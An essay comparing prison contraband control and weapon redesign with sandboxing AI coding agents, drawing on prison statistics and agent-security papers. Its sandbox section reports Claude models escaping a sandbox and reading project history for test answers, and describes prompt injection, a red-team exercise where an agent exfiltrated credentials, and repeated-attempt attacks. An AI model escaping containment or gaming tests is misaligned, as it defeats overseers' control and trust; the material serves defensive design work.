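# What contraband control in prisons teaches about containing AI agents

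## What counts as contraband, and what an AI sandbox is

Contraband control is the work of keeping forbidden things out of prisoners' hands. Officers search people and cells, open the mail, run scanners at the gate and decide what the prison shop may sell. They cannot ban everything, because people who live in a prison for years need clothes, food, medicine, letters, visits and work, and almost any of these can be used for something other than its intended purpose. Engineers who deploy AI agents face a similar problem. An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking actions through software tools. Engineers commonly confine it in a sandbox, a restricted computing environment that limits which files, programs and networks the agent can reach, but the sandbox must still contain enough for the agent to do its job. Prisons have dealt with this problem for much longer, and some of their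 experience has been measured.

### Four kinds of contraband

*The Sociology of Contraband* (Peterson, Kim and Shukla, 2024) starts from a 1985 definition by the criminologists Kalinich and Stojkovic, in which contraband is whatever is "unauthorized by the formal prison administration". Under this definition, an item is contraband if the prison has not approved it, whether or not it is dangerous, and approval can change from one month to the next. The US Code of Federal Regulations, which governs federal prisons, adds a test of harm by limiting contraband to prohibited material that staff can reasonably expect to cause injury or upset the prison's safety, security or good order.

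Following a scheme from 2023, Peterson and colleagues sort contraband into four classes:

- things that are illegal or forbidden almost anywhere, such as illicit drugs;
- things that prisons in particular forbid, such as mobile phones, cigarettes, alcohol and cash;
- things that a prison allows in one place and forbids in another, such as a tool that leaves the workshop;
- things that a prison allows until someone modifies them in a way that threatens safety, such as materials turned into weapons or food turned into alcohol.

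A prison can try to keep out drugs and phones entirely, but it can't do the same with workshop tools and altered goods, because it supplied them itself. Under the federal rules in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Inmate Property*, a prisoner can hold contraband without ever having received anything forbidden, because altering an item or keeping too much of it can be enough. The rules separate "hard" contraband (weapons, intoxicants, usually currency) from "nuisance" contraband, which includes altered belongings, spoiled food, and excessive amounts of newspapers, letters or goods from the commissary, the shop where prisoners buy approved items.

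*Contraband and Interdiction Modalities Used in Correctional Facilities* (Peterson, Kim and Shukla, 2024) describes three broad aims of contraband control. Administrators try to keep contraband out, through searches and scanners at the points of entry. They try to find and remove what is already inside, through cell searches, detection equipment and intelligence. They also try to reduce demand, for instance with drug and alcohol programmes. Entry checks leave a gap because guards have no reason to stop permitted items such as toothbrushes, and staff at the prisons and jails the researchers visited said that a large portion of contraband starts as permitted items.

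### How much prisons find

A find, which American studies call a recovery, is a recorded discovery of contraband. His Majesty's Prison and Probation Service (HMPPS, 2026) counted 76,740 incidents of finds in England and Wales in the year to March 2026, the highest total in its series. Incident rates in the same bulletin imply a population of about 87,000 prisoners, so staff recorded nearly nine incidents for every ten prisoners.

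| Incidents of finds, England and Wales | Year to March 2025 | Year to March 2026 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drugs | 26,359 | 26,630 | +1% |
| Weapons | 13,017 | 13,284 | +2% |
| Mobile phones | 12,166 | 11,916 | −2% |
| All finds | 74,764 | 76,740 | +3% |

These are counts of incidents, and one incident can turn up several things: the 11,916 phone incidents yielded 15,375 phones.

HMPPS warns against reading the table as a measure of how much contraband prisoners hold. A higher figure may only mean that staff found more of what was there. The figures also depend on how staff record what they find. The Ministry of Justice's *Guide to HMPPS Annual Digest 2025-26* (2026) explains that prisons changed their recording system in March 2022, adding categories and making it easier to log several items at once, so earlier years are not directly comparable with later ones.

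Changes in the rules also affect the number of finds. Finds in the category "other" rose by 20 percent to 14,159, which HMPPS attributes partly to a change in the types of vape that prisons permit. That is a rise of roughly 2,400 incidents, more than the rise of just under 2,000 in the overall total. An incident can fall under several categories, so subtracting one rise from the other would be misleading. Still, some of the year's increase probably came from prisoners holding items that prisons had previously allowed.

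Random drug tests should give a better idea of what goes undetected, because they do not depend on where officers choose to look. HMPPS carried out 56,679 in the year, but only 82 prisons met their required testing level each month, too few for a reliable national estimate. HMPPS instead refers readers to the figure for 2017–18, when 21 percent of tests were positive.

In HM Chief Inspector of Prisons' *Annual Report 2025–26* (2026), 41 percent of the men who answered the inspectors' survey said it was easy to get drugs in their prison. In category B training prisons, which hold sentenced men under fairly high security and are meant to prepare them for work, the share was 57 percent. And 39 percent said it was easy to get medication that nobody had prescribed to them, which may well include medicine that the prison's health service gave to someone else. These answers are subjective and give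 no quantities, but they don't rise just because officers search harder. They are also hard to reconcile with the idea that 26,630 drug finds represent most of the supply.

The United States has no national statistics of this sort. The closest substitute is the National Survey of Correctional Contraband, which Peterson and colleagues developed at the Urban Institute, a research organisation in Washington, with the American Correctional Association. They approached nine state prison systems, and six took part: Arkansas, Florida, Oregon, Tennessee, Texas and Wyoming. Between August and December 2019, officials in those states answered questions about the 301 adult prisons under their control, about a fifth of the country's state prisons. The questions covered each prison's population, staffing, programmes, search methods, contraband entry routes and finds in calendar year 2018. A find meant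 any incident in which staff recovered contraband, whether or not anyone was disciplined for it.

The average prison in the survey held 986 people and reported about 34 weapon finds, 31 phone finds and 28 drug finds over the year. These figures are now dated, and prisons varied widely, with some reporting no weapons and one reporting 585. Prisons that used more kinds of search and detection also tended to report more finds, which is another reason not to treat a count of finds as a count of contraband.

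In a rough comparison, weapon finds come to about 34 per thousand prisoners in the American survey and about 150 per thousand in the latest figures for England and Wales. Prisoners in England and Wales may hold more weapons, but the gap could also come from differences in what the two systems record, how hard they search and which years the figures cover. We can't separate these explanations using the counts alone.

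The survey is weakest on modified or altered property, the category that matters most for the comparison with AI. Nearly every prison could report its weapons, phones and drugs, but only 50 of the 301 gave any figure for altered property, even though staff on the site visits described it as a large part of the problem. Prisons will have recorded some altered goods as the weapons or alcohol they became. In those cases, the records show what staff confiscated but not what the prison originally issued.

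### An agent at work in a sandbox

*Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) uses the programmer Simon Willison's definition of an AI agent: "An LLM agent runs tools in a loop to achieve a goal." By itself, an LLM, or large language model, can only take in text and produce text. An ordinary program called the runtime gives the model the user's request and a description of the available tools. When the model's output contains a request to use a tool, the runtime carries it out, adds the result to the text so far and gives all of it back to the model. This repeats until the task is complete or the runtime reaches its step limit.

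Most agents in wide use today are coding agents. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) names Claude Code, Codex, Cursor and Gemini as examples, which have reached millions of users. In an ordinary coding task, a developer whose online shop charges some customers the wrong delivery fee asks an agent to find and fix the fault.

The agent first needs the files containing the shop's source code, its tests and the description of the fault. It also needs programs to search, edit and run that code, and usually a shell, which accepts almost any command the computer can run. If the repair requires a software library that the project does not have, the agent needs a package manager to install it, with network access for the download. The agent may also look up documentation online, and unless the model runs on the same machine, every turn of the loop sends a message to the company that hosts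 the model.

The agent also needs some credentials, which are passwords, keys or tokens that give their holder access to a system. Here it might use one to reach the model and another to submit the finished repair. But the agent can usually reach more credentials than these. *AgentBouncer* (Joos and Pradel, 2026) describes a coding agent's typical working environment as one that contains passwords and API keys (credentials that one program uses to call another), all of which the agent can read and none of which should ever reach an untrusted machine. *Sandlock* (Wang and Zheng, 2026) points out that on a developer's own computer, the agent works beside the source code for the developer's other projects and the keys for logging in to other machines.

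A sandbox limits an agent to what its task requires. *Externalization in LLM Agents* (2026) describes agents of the Codex type, which run each task on a remote computer with limited network access and computing resources. Each task has its own copy of the files, so any damage the agent does to them leaves the originals intact. Claude Code runs on the user's own machine, and according to Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, its sandbox lets the agent read files, restricts writing to the project's workspace and blocks the network by default. Claude Cowork, the company's agent for general office work, originally ran inside a virtual machine, a simulated computer with its own operating system, and its code still does. The user chooses a folder to share with it, and the user's credentials stay outside the virtual machine, in the host computer's own store. An egress control is any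 rule about what data may leave a sandbox and where it may go.

*Code as Agent Harness* (2026) arranges such permissions in three tiers. In the lowest tier, an agent may only browse the code and read the logs. In the middle tier, it may also edit files, run tests and temporarily install libraries inside an isolated workspace. The highest tier covers network access, credentials, publishing and destructive operations, and a human must approve each action. A job that seems to belong in the middle tier, such as the delivery-fee repair, can need a permission from the highest tier within its first few minutes, because installing a new library normally requires network access.

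This happens often enough that several of the engineers treat it as the central difficulty. Wang and Zheng call network access "essential but dangerous". The step that installs a library needs the network and permission to write files, while the step that tests the result should have neither, and they note that a rule fixed before the agent starts cannot easily separate the two. Joos and Pradel complain more generally that fixed sandboxes restrict an agent either so much that honest work fails or so little that attacks succeed. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* reports that when a command fails inside the sandbox, some products may ask the user whether to run it again without one.

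### Three sources of trouble

Anthropic divides the risks of agents by where the trouble begins, and the division is worth keeping because the word "misuse" blurs it.

Sometimes the user causes the harm, whether deliberately or through carelessness. The developer may be in a hurry to fix the delivery fault and tell the agent to bypass a safety check, or may have it run a destructive command that the developer does not understand.

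An agent can also take a harmful action that nobody asked for. Anthropic has seen its Claude models escape a sandbox to complete a task, and look through a project's recorded history for the answers to a coding test. In both cases the model was trying to do its assigned task in a way its developers had not meant to allow. Anthropic says that more capable models make fewer plain errors but are better at "finding unexpected paths to a goal", so the risk may not shrink as models improve.

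Outsiders can also attack an agent through the material it handles. The best-known method is prompt injection, in which someone places instructions in a file, a web page or the output of a tool, and the model follows them as if they came from its user. Outsiders can also succeed without persuading the model of anything. Joos and Pradel consider three other routes: tools that secretly do more than their descriptions state, harmful scripts already on the machine, and projects whose innocent-looking tests carry out an attack when the agent runs them, as a good programmer would. They combined 85 harmful goals with these four routes to make 340 test attacks, 99.41 percent of which succeeded against an agent with no supervision. Because the attacks were built for the test, this figure indicates what tends to happen when an agent meets one, but not how often that happens in ordinary use.

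The source of the trouble matters for some defences and hardly at all for others. Training a model to recognise hidden instructions helps against outsiders, but when the user types the harmful request, there may be nothing hidden. Training also, in Anthropic's account, affects only what an agent tends to do, while a sandbox limits what it can do. If a credential never enters the sandbox, nobody can steal it from there, whether the attempt starts with a careless developer, an over-eager model or a thief.

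The drawback is that the agent cannot use the credential either. Wang and Zheng describe a combination that security engineers particularly fear: access to private data, a channel to the outside world, and exposure to material from strangers. But they concede that a legitimate step in an agent's work often needs all three at once. Prisons face a similar problem because they have to hand out objects, such as mops for cleaning floors, that can become weapons. American surveys of improvised weapons, which are ordinary prison objects used as weapons or made into them, list razors, padlocks, and mop and broom handles among the materials.

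In design, an affordance is a use that an object or tool makes possible, whether or not anyone intended it. A mop affords cleaning and a few other things. A package manager affords installing the library that the delivery-fee repair needs, along with many libraries that the repair doesn't need. Prison staff and sandbox designers both have to supply useful things to someone who may find other uses for them, and to work out how much of the unwanted use they can prevent before those things stop being useful.

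## Weapons made from permitted objects, and attempts to redesign the objects

In the early 2000s, researchers at Johns Hopkins University tried to find out which ordinary prison objects are made into weapons, so that engineers at the university could redesign them. *Inmate-made weapons in prison facilities* (Lincoln, Chen and colleagues, 2006) reports their counts. Such counts are rare. Only one study in the systematic review *Profiling the Occupational Injuries Sustained by Custody Officers* gives a rate for officers' injuries from weapons, and that rate is identical to the one in the Johns Hopkins survey.

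### A year of weapons in 70 prisons

The researchers invited all 50 states to take part, and 13 agreed. They drew a random sample of 101 of the 187 medium- and maximum-security prisons in those states, and 70 prisons in ten states replied. At each one, an employee named by the warden reviewed the incident reports for a 12-month period in 2002–03 and listed the weapons that officers had confiscated or that prisoners had used to injure someone. The employee also recorded what each weapon was made of and where the material came from, when the reports included this.

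The lists came to 1,326 weapons. Officers had confiscated 1,086 of these. Prisoners had injured other prisoners with 203 and staff with 37.

The prison shop was the most common source named in the reports, supplying the material for 277 of the confiscated weapons, or 26 percent. The kitchen came next with 10 percent. The source was unknown for 39 percent. The most common material was miscellaneous metal, including pieces that prisoners had pulled from ceiling vents and fences. An officer can trace a padlock or a razor to the shop more easily than a strip of metal to a particular vent, so the weapons of unknown source may well have come from the building more often, and from the shop less often, than the others did.

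New York City's jails offer some support for this suspicion. Nearly 80 percent of the 2,100 weapons that officers recovered in 2014 were homemade from materials that prisoners had scrounged inside the jails, the news agency AP reported, citing a study by the city's Board of Correction, which oversees them. The Board said the decaying Rikers Island complex, parts of which date from the 1930s, gave prisoners plenty of raw material in its old radiator pipes and plastic light fittings. Prisoners would still have these materials if the shop changed what it sells.

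City officials had blamed smuggled razor blades for a rise in stabbings and slashings, from 25 in 2009 to 90 in 2014. The Board's count seems to contradict them, but it isn't conclusive, because officers recovered a weapon after only about 20 percent of stabbings between prisoners. Smuggled blades could have been used in many of the stabbings even if they were a small share of the weapons found.

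### Confiscated weapons and weapons that hurt people

The Johns Hopkins survey shows a similar mismatch, and here the numbers are good enough to describe it. Most of the weapons that officers confiscated were sharp, but most of those that injured staff were blunt.

| Type of weapon | Confiscated | Injured a prisoner | Injured staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cutting or piercing (homemade knives, daggers, razors) | 898 (83%) | 101 (50%) | 11 (30%) |
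| Blunt (clubs, weighted objects) | 172 (16%) | 77 (38%) | 21 (57%) |
| Hot substances, other, unknown | 16 (1%) | 25 (12%) | 5 (14%) |
| All | 1,086 | 203 | 37 |

Most of the blunt weapons in the last column were everyday objects, such as broom handles and pitchers, that prisoners picked up on the spot and used unaltered. Brooms and dustpans account for 15 of the 37 injuries to staff. Officers confiscated about eight sharp weapons for every one that injured somebody, but only slightly more than one club for every one that did.

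Lincoln and colleagues explain that nobody regards a broom as a weapon until someone swings it, so officers have no reason to confiscate it beforehand. They add that prisoners may have made many of the sharp weapons to defend themselves or frighten others, without planning an attack. Blades may also have injured few staff partly because officers had confiscated so many of them. The survey doesn't show how much each of these factors contributes.

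The figures for staff have another weakness. *Improving Correctional Officer Safety* (Biermann, 2007), the final report of the redesign project, reproduces an earlier draft of the survey paper. That draft says that 18 of the 37 injured staff worked at a single prison and that 14 of them were injured in one melee, which the published version leaves out. If the prisoners in that fight mostly seized brooms, one incident could account for two-thirds of the blunt weapons in the last column. The figure of 57 percent is therefore weak evidence on its own, but the broader point still holds because blunt objects also caused 38 percent of the injuries to prisoners, where the numbers are larger.

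The survey has other weaknesses, which its authors acknowledge. The ten states volunteered, so the results may not hold for the rest of the country. Four of them reported no staff injuries from weapons. Prisons had different rules on what to confiscate. Where each confiscated weapon meant more paperwork, officers had a reason not to record it. One state, with 16 of the sampled prisons, gave no figures on confiscations, so the true ratio of confiscated weapons to injuries was probably higher than the table implies.

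The American survey found one weapon injury per thousand staff in the year. Lincoln and colleagues put the cost in wages and medical care at about $1.1 million. In the systematic review, rates for all non-fatal injuries to officers are much higher, at about 16 to 44 per thousand. Most of those injuries would still happen even if every object in a prison were perfectly redesigned.

### Toothbrushes, razors and brooms

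Johns Hopkins's Applied Physics Laboratory took on the redesign with money from the US Department of Justice. A working group of 14 people, eight of them from corrections, ranked the materials that turned up most often or seemed most dangerous. Razors and hard plastic tied for first, followed by personal padlocks, toothbrushes, mop and broom handles, and fencing. Hard plastic ranked so high because metal detectors miss it, a problem the group thought was too large for its budget.

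The group also decided to address weapons that could kill before those that could only injure. This defensible choice helps explain why brooms were near the bottom of the list even though they accounted for the most injuries to staff.

The engineers required each object to be strong enough for its job but too weak to serve as a weapon. This is possible only if the job needs less strength than a weapon does, and the size of that difference varies by object.

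The gap is wide for a toothbrush, because brushing teeth takes very little force. Manufacturers mould ordinary handles from plastics that soften when heated and harden again in whatever shape they take. Biermann and his colleagues cast theirs from polymers that do not melt once cured. Most of the handle was too soft and rubbery to sharpen to a point, with a firmer section near the head to bear the pressure of brushing. In another version, fillers made the handle crumble if someone tried to reshape it. The fillers also lowered the cost of each brush by reducing the amount of polymer in it.

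The razor was harder to redesign because it has to cut. The engineers gave it the same kind of handle and left the edge of the blade unchanged, but they cut slots into the metal behind the edge. The blade would hold together during a shave and break into short pieces if anyone tried to take it out. Biermann thought these pieces would be very difficult to make into a weapon. His team was modifying commercial blades, which already had holes in them, and he thought a blade designed from scratch could break into smaller pieces. The slots limit the size of a piece but not its sharpness, so the design offers less protection against someone who wants only a small blade, for instance to injure himself.

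For the broom, the team made a handle with a stiff foam core and a soft foam covering. It was firm enough to sweep with, but if someone hit a person with it, it would bend and then break before doing severe damage.

The first soft brush handles needed stiffening, so the engineers put a thin fibreglass rod inside. They then realised that a prisoner could pull out the rod and use it as a weapon. They replaced it with a cardboard one and also designed a shorter, thicker handle that needed no rod. Making the brush usable had briefly reintroduced the hazard they were trying to remove, and they noticed only because they examined the parts separately as well as the finished brush.

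To find such mistakes more systematically, the working group considered asking engineering students to turn the prototypes into weapons, or holding a contest among prison officers to do the same. Biermann's account of the evaluation describes changes to the designs but doesn't mention a contest.

The project also did not measure any effect on violence. It produced prototypes, and Johns Hopkins was still looking for a company to license them when the money ran out in September 2006. Several state and local prison services had asked when they could try the new objects. The project supports the claim that engineers can make a toothbrush that is hard to turn into a knife, but it does not show whether prisoners with such toothbrushes would injure fewer people. A prisoner who cannot sharpen a toothbrush may still be able to make a weapon from part of a vent.

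The British government has since taken the simpler approach of replacing razors. It tested alternatives to wet-shave razors at six sites in men's prisons and one in women's during 2022 and 2023. In an answer reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Prisoners*, ministers promised to judge the pilots by their effect on violence and self-harm. In May, Argar (2024), a justice minister, announced that after two further pilots, at Leicester and Swansea, his department would begin to withdraw wet-shave razors from closed men's prisons. Prisoners would get electric shavers designed for the prison service. The change would cost over £1.5 million in the first 30 prisons, or roughly £50,000 each.

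Argar gave no figures for assaults or injuries at the pilot sites. Figures from the rollout may also be hard to interpret, because the department chose the 30 prisons with the highest levels of violence. Violence at prisons chosen after an unusually bad period tends to fall somewhat anyway, so a simple before-and-after comparison would overstate the shavers' effect.

### Cheaper measures

Few prisons can commission a new kind of plastic, and staff who answered the Johns Hopkins survey described what they did instead. Some prison shops sold padlocks and toothbrushes only in small sizes, and food only in pouches. Some prisons allowed only appliances with transparent cases. To make damage easier to see, some staff used bright paint on the ties that hold fences together, so a missing tie would stand out, and put sealant around fittings that prisoners might take apart, so a break in the seal would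 show. Others fixed lockers to the wall or used screws that ordinary tools cannot turn.

Some prisons also issued razors one at a time and required each prisoner to hand his back after shaving. New Zealand has a version of this rule, set out in the Department of Corrections' *F.06 Disposable safety razor*. A prisoner in a maximum-security, high-security, remand or youth unit may have one disposable razor a day on request, and staff should, where possible, give it to him while he is locked in his cell.

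Issuing razors and collecting them after use leaves them as dangerous as before, but prisoners have them for less time and in fewer places. A transparent radio can hold a blade as easily as an opaque one, but an officer is more likely to see it. Both measures depend on officers checking, so they shift part of the burden from the engineer to the person doing the searches. A prisoner who returns a razor without its blade, for example, faces consequences only if an officer checks it.

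Tracking or marking an object has the advantage of leaving it fully useful. A prisoner shaves as well with a razor he must return as with one he may keep, and a painted fence tie holds a fence as well as a plain one. Corrections1, a news site for corrections staff, recommends mops made of plastic instead of metal and wood, but warns that prisons cannot take away everything that might become a weapon. It advises officers to concentrate on detecting weapons and deterring their use.

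### Kitchens after the attack at Frankland

On 12 April 2025, Hashem Abedi, one of the plotters of the Manchester Arena bombing, threw hot oil at officers at HMP Frankland, a high-security prison near Durham. Police believe he then used improvised bladed weapons, according to Durham Police's *Statement following serious assault at Frankland Prison* (2025). The attack took place in a Separation Centre, a small unit for prisoners whom the authorities consider likely to draw others into terrorism. Abedi had access to a kitchen where prisoners could cook for themselves. Newbury Today's *Protective gear review for prison guards after Manchester bomb plotter attack* reported that four officers were injured, three of them seriously, and that the Ministry of Justice responded by suspending access to kitchens in the separation units.

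The engineers' rule doesn't work for hot oil. Nobody can redesign the oil, because any oil hot enough to fry food will also burn skin. Searches do little to help, because the oil is a weapon only for the few minutes when it is hot. In the Johns Hopkins survey, officers confiscated three hot substances in a year when prisoners injured 14 people with such substances. To prevent these attacks, a prison has to take away the kitchen, control who may use it, or keep people at a distance while it is in use.

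The government asked Jonathan Hall, the lawyer who reviews Britain's terrorism legislation, to examine how the centres worked. In *Independent Review of Separation Centres*, Hall (2025) argued against removing the kitchens permanently. Prisoners value them highly, so access gives them a strong reason to behave well, and removing it for everyone destroys that incentive. He also thought it unfair to treat all the prisoners alike because of what one of them had done. He proposed tiers, with kitchens in the least restrictive tier and prisoners moving up or down according to the risk they posed to staff.

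The difficulty with this proposal is that a prisoner's conduct may not reveal the risk. Phil Copple, the prison service's director general of operations, told a conference that nobody had seen the attack coming and that nothing in the prisoner's behaviour had pointed to it, the Morning Star reported. A prisoner who behaves well to get access to a kitchen looks the same to staff as one who simply behaves well. Hall recognised this and wanted staff to take account of a prisoner's original offence and any earlier violence in custody. He pointed out that Abedi had already attacked an officer at another prison, Belmarsh, in 2020. Hall thought Abedi's record might justify holding him in the most restrictive tier, away from any kitchen.

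Hall also lists two previous attacks by convicted terrorists on staff in Separation Centres, in 2019 and 2020. The first fractured an officer's eye socket and damaged his teeth, and he was unable to return to work. In both attacks the prisoner used his fists, so redesigning or withdrawing objects would not have prevented them.

The Ministry of Justice's *Government response to the Independent Review of Separation Centres* (2026) accepted all 13 of Hall's recommendations, including the tiers. Ministers had already made stab-proof vests compulsory for officers in the centres in June 2025. A vest gives little protection against hot oil, but it protects against a blade made from a toothbrush, a vent or anything else, so the prison does not have to predict which object prisoners will use next.

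### Impulse and planning

The examples of brooms and kitchens suggest that redesign works better against impulsive attacks than planned ones. Someone who loses his temper uses what is within reach. If that is a broom that bends, he may do little harm with it, and his anger may pass before he finds a better weapon. Someone who has been preparing for weeks can look for another material, so blocking one object only delays him.

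Psychiatric hospitals rely on the first half of this argument when they remove ligature points, fixtures that a patient could use for suicide. The case for removing them assumes that a crisis can pass before the patient finds another means. That case is weaker for a patient who has made a plan and is waiting for a chance.

The second half has some support from prisoners. *The meaning and use of weapons in an English remand prison* (2024) reports interviews with six men at HMP Thameside in London, all with a record of carrying weapons in prison. They said that anyone with enough motivation could adapt something available, including goods from the prison shop. One thought that long hours locked in a cell made this easier, because a prisoner had little to do but think about it. The men also chose weapons to suit the place where they expected to fight. The interviews show what determined prisoners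 can do, but the sample was limited to men who had succeeded, so prisoners who gave up when the easy materials disappeared would not have appeared in it.

Older evidence suggests that it does matter how hard weapons are to make. In *Weapons Used in Prison Assault*, Atlas (1983) compared armed attacks in four Florida prisons and found large differences between the prisons. He attributed these mostly to how freely prisoners could move about to make weapons and to the prisoners' security class. Since the prisons held different kinds of prisoner, movement may explain less than it seems to. But freedom of movement should not matter at all if any motivated prisoner could easily make a weapon anywhere.

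If the argument is right, redesign should work best on brooms, which prisoners mostly grab in the moment. The Johns Hopkins group instead gave priority to razors and hard plastic, which prisoners turn into weapons in advance and could replace with something else. The group had a good reason, since a blade is more likely to kill. Still, a prison that could afford to redesign only one object might prevent more injuries to staff by choosing the broom, although nobody has compared the two.

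### Removing affordances from a sandbox

Engineers can apply the Johns Hopkins rule to each thing in an agent's sandbox by asking how much of it the agent needs to do its job and how much it would need to cause harm. The answers vary widely, as they do for toothbrushes and hot oil.

The gap is widest for credentials. Submitting the repaired code in the delivery-fee example requires a password or key, but the agent does not need to read it. Claude Cowork keeps the user's own credentials outside the virtual machine, and Anthropic gives the machine a separate token with narrower powers for each session. The token is somewhat like a razor that officers hand out for one shave, except that nobody has to collect it afterwards. Cancelling the token disables every copy and does not affect the user's own credentials.

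In an internal exercise at Anthropic in February 2026, a researcher tricked a colleague into starting Claude Code with a prompt that looked like routine task instructions. The prompt included a request to read a file of credentials and send its contents to an outside address. Claude did so in 24 of 25 runs. The instruction came from its own user, and Anthropic remarks that a human contractor would have done the same. The company concluded that only the environment could have stopped the leak, by keeping the file out of the agent's reach or by blocking the message.

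If credentials are kept outside, someone has to decide in advance what the agent's substitute token may do. If the token covers submitting a repair but not reading the list of reported faults, the agent stops and waits for a human. Someone must also build and defend the system that holds the real credential and acts for the agent, which can introduce new weaknesses. Anthropic found that well-tested isolation software held up, while the parts it had built itself failed.

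Claude Code had a flaw similar to the problem with the fibreglass rod. The program reads a project's settings when it starts, so that each project can bring its own configuration. Between mid-2025 and January 2026, outsiders reported three vulnerabilities in which material from a project could make the program run a stranger's commands before the user had agreed to trust that project. Anthropic changed the program so that it doesn't use this material until the user has agreed. As with the toothbrush, a part that helped the product work could also do harm, and the designers kept its function but changed how they supplied it.

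File access is a less clear case. Cowork can let an agent only read a folder, read and write to it, or read and write but not delete. With read-only access, the agent in the delivery-fee example could find the fault and describe the repair, but the developer would have to make it. This restriction makes the agent much less useful for repairs but no less useful for answering questions about the code. Anthropic notes that a company can use an agent far more widely if the agent can only read a database than if it can change the live system.

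The ban on deleting interferes less with the agent's work. The agent can still make the repair, though it will leave behind temporary files and old versions that somebody else has to clear up. The ban doesn't fully protect files, because an agent that can write to a file can ruin its contents without deleting it. Read-only access prevents this damage but doesn't keep files secret. An agent that can read a private file and send a message can leak the file, so limits on file access need to be combined with egress controls.

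The gap is smallest with tools. An engineer can replace the shell with a few narrow tools, perhaps one that runs this project's tests and another that edits files in this folder. Like the soft toothbrush, each does its own job and little else. The agent might complete the delivery-fee repair with just those two, but it would fail if the fault lay somewhere the engineer had not expected, such as in a library that the agent needed to replace.

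Anthropic's general view is that coding agents have limited usefulness without access to the user's files, shell and network, though it gives no figures for how many jobs fail under restrictions of this kind. The problem resembles the one with hot oil. The same command deletes unwanted files and needed ones, and a program that repairs the shop's delivery fees uses the same operations as one that corrupts them. A designer cannot weaken these operations enough to prevent the harm without also preventing the useful work.

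Engineers can limit what a tool can affect instead of weakening the tool. When Claude runs code in Anthropic's chat product, it does so in a temporary container on the company's servers, which lasts for one session and has no connection to the user's files. Claude can use its tools freely there because there is little for it to damage. Anthropic acknowledges that the container limits what Claude can accomplish as much as it limits possible harm. A prison equivalent would be having a man cook alone in a locked kitchen, which would remove the risk to officers but also most of the benefit of a shared kitchen.

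Strong isolation also makes an agent harder to monitor. Prison staff favour transparent appliances because they can see inside them, but security software on a host computer cannot see inside a virtual machine. Companies that considered Cowork asked Anthropic why their monitoring tools could not observe activity inside the virtual machine that contained Claude. Anthropic now lets administrators collect event logs afterwards, and concedes that this is not the same as watching live.

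The distinction between impulse and planning applies only partly to AI agents. An agent that meets an obstacle and reaches for whatever else is available resembles the prisoner with the broom, except that its "impulse" does not fade. It can keep trying alternatives until it finishes the task or reaches its step limit, and in that respect it is more like the man who has all day in his cell to think.

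Persistence also helps an outsider who attacks the agent. On a test of hidden instructions, attackers succeeded against an older model, Claude Opus 4.7, in about 0.1 percent of single attempts, but in 5 to 6 percent of cases when they could make 100 attempts and adapt each time. Defences that rely on the model's judgment are therefore more likely to fail as the number of attempts grows. A credential the agent doesn't have stays unavailable however many times an attacker tries, but an agent that still has a shell and a network connection can try many other things.

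## Lists of permitted property, and limits on how much

Redesigning a toothbrush or withholding a credential deals with one hazard but leaves the prisoner's other belongings and the agent's other tools in place. Prisons therefore also regulate each prisoner's belongings as a whole. They use an allowlist, a list of what a prisoner may have, and refuse everything else. Prisons in England and Wales also cap the total volume of each prisoner's property, whatever the items are.

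### What a line on the list permits

The US Code of Federal Regulations ordinarily allows a federal prisoner to have only what he was permitted to keep on arrival, what staff issued to him, what he bought in the commissary, and what staff approved for him to receive. Even an item that looks harmless is not allowed if he got it any other way.

The Federal Bureau of Prisons' *Inmate Personal Property* (2026), which replaced a 2011 policy in May, lets a prisoner have either one radio or one MP3 player, and one watch, but not a smartwatch. Prisoners may keep 25 loose photographs and one album. Men may buy clothes only in grey or white. Parcels from home may contain only medical devices and the clothes a prisoner will wear on release.

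Permission often depends on more than the object. A warden may approve extra items for one prison, but the shop must label them "for local use only", and a prisoner who moves must post them elsewhere at his own expense. Medicine is allowed for the patient it was prescribed for, but if anyone else has it, it is in the same class of contraband as a weapon. The Bureau also bars anything that appears altered, and any object, dangerous or not, that staff could not search without destroying it.

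Prisons in England and Wales use a national facilities list and a local one, and they make access to some items depend on behaviour. According to the Prisoners' Advice Service's *Incentives and Earned Privilege Scheme (IEPS)* (2020), prisoners could have a games console only on the upper two of three levels, Standard and Enhanced. The details may have changed since, but governors still reward good conduct with extra possessions.

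Under *The Prison Rules 1999*, a prisoner commits an offence if he has an unauthorised article or "a greater quantity of any article than he is authorised to have". He also commits an offence if, without permission, he hands over an article that he may have only for his own use. American federal staff must seize altered or excessive property as contraband, but they decide separately whether to discipline the prisoner for it. In both countries, an entry such as "one radio" on a list of permitted property means that a particular prisoner may have one radio, in a particular prison, in its original state.

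These conditions cause disputes, especially when prisoners move between prisons. According to HM Inspectorate of Prisons' *Unpacking prisoner property* (2026), the prisons ombudsman analysed 5,610 property complaints from 2019 to 2024 and found that staff sometimes confiscated items that the previous prison had allowed. Property accounted for 27 percent of all complaints to the ombudsman in 2023–24. Under HMPPS's *Prisoners' Property Policy Framework* (2022), governors should normally let a new arrival keep such an item unless it threatens safety or breaks the volume limit. If the item wears out, the prisoner can replace it only if it is on the new prison's list.

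### Whitemoor and the two boxes

On the evening of 9 September 1994, six men escaped from the Special Security Unit at Whitemoor, a prison in Cambridgeshire. A review in the London Review of Books called the unit "a prison within a prison". It held ten of the most dangerous prisoners in the country, and seven officers were on duty. The Independent reported that five of the six belonged to the IRA and the other was an armed robber who had already tried to escape from another prison by helicopter.

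Sir John Woodcock, a former senior police officer, led the inquiry. His report made 64 recommendations. One of the main ones, according to The Independent's summary, was to improve the control of prisoners' property and the searching of their cells. The Home Secretary placed a timetable for carrying out the recommendations in the parliamentary library the following February, according to Hansard (1995), the record of Parliament.

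The Prison Service responded with what it called volumetric control. In a letter printed in Hansard (1996) that May, an official told an MP that the service was introducing the system across all its prisons "as a result of Sir John Woodcock's report". Each prisoner could hold two boxes of property, plus one outsize item, legal papers, bedding and an extra set of clothing. A second letter, printed in Hansard (1996) a month later, gave the aim as "facilitating more effective searching".

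A limit on how much a prisoner can own makes it practical to search everything in his cell, which a list of permitted items can't do alone. A prisoner might own 400 permitted magazines, and an officer with half an hour to search the cell would have to leave most of them unopened. If everything fits in two boxes, the officer can handle each object. The prisoner can still fill his boxes with whatever he prefers from the list.

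Each box now measures 70 by 55 by 25 centimetres and may weigh up to 15 kilograms. An additional half-box for food and other consumables brings the allowance to about 240 litres, roughly the capacity of a British household wheelie bin. The limit covers property in storage as well as in the cell, because HMPPS also wants everything a prisoner owns to travel with him when he moves.

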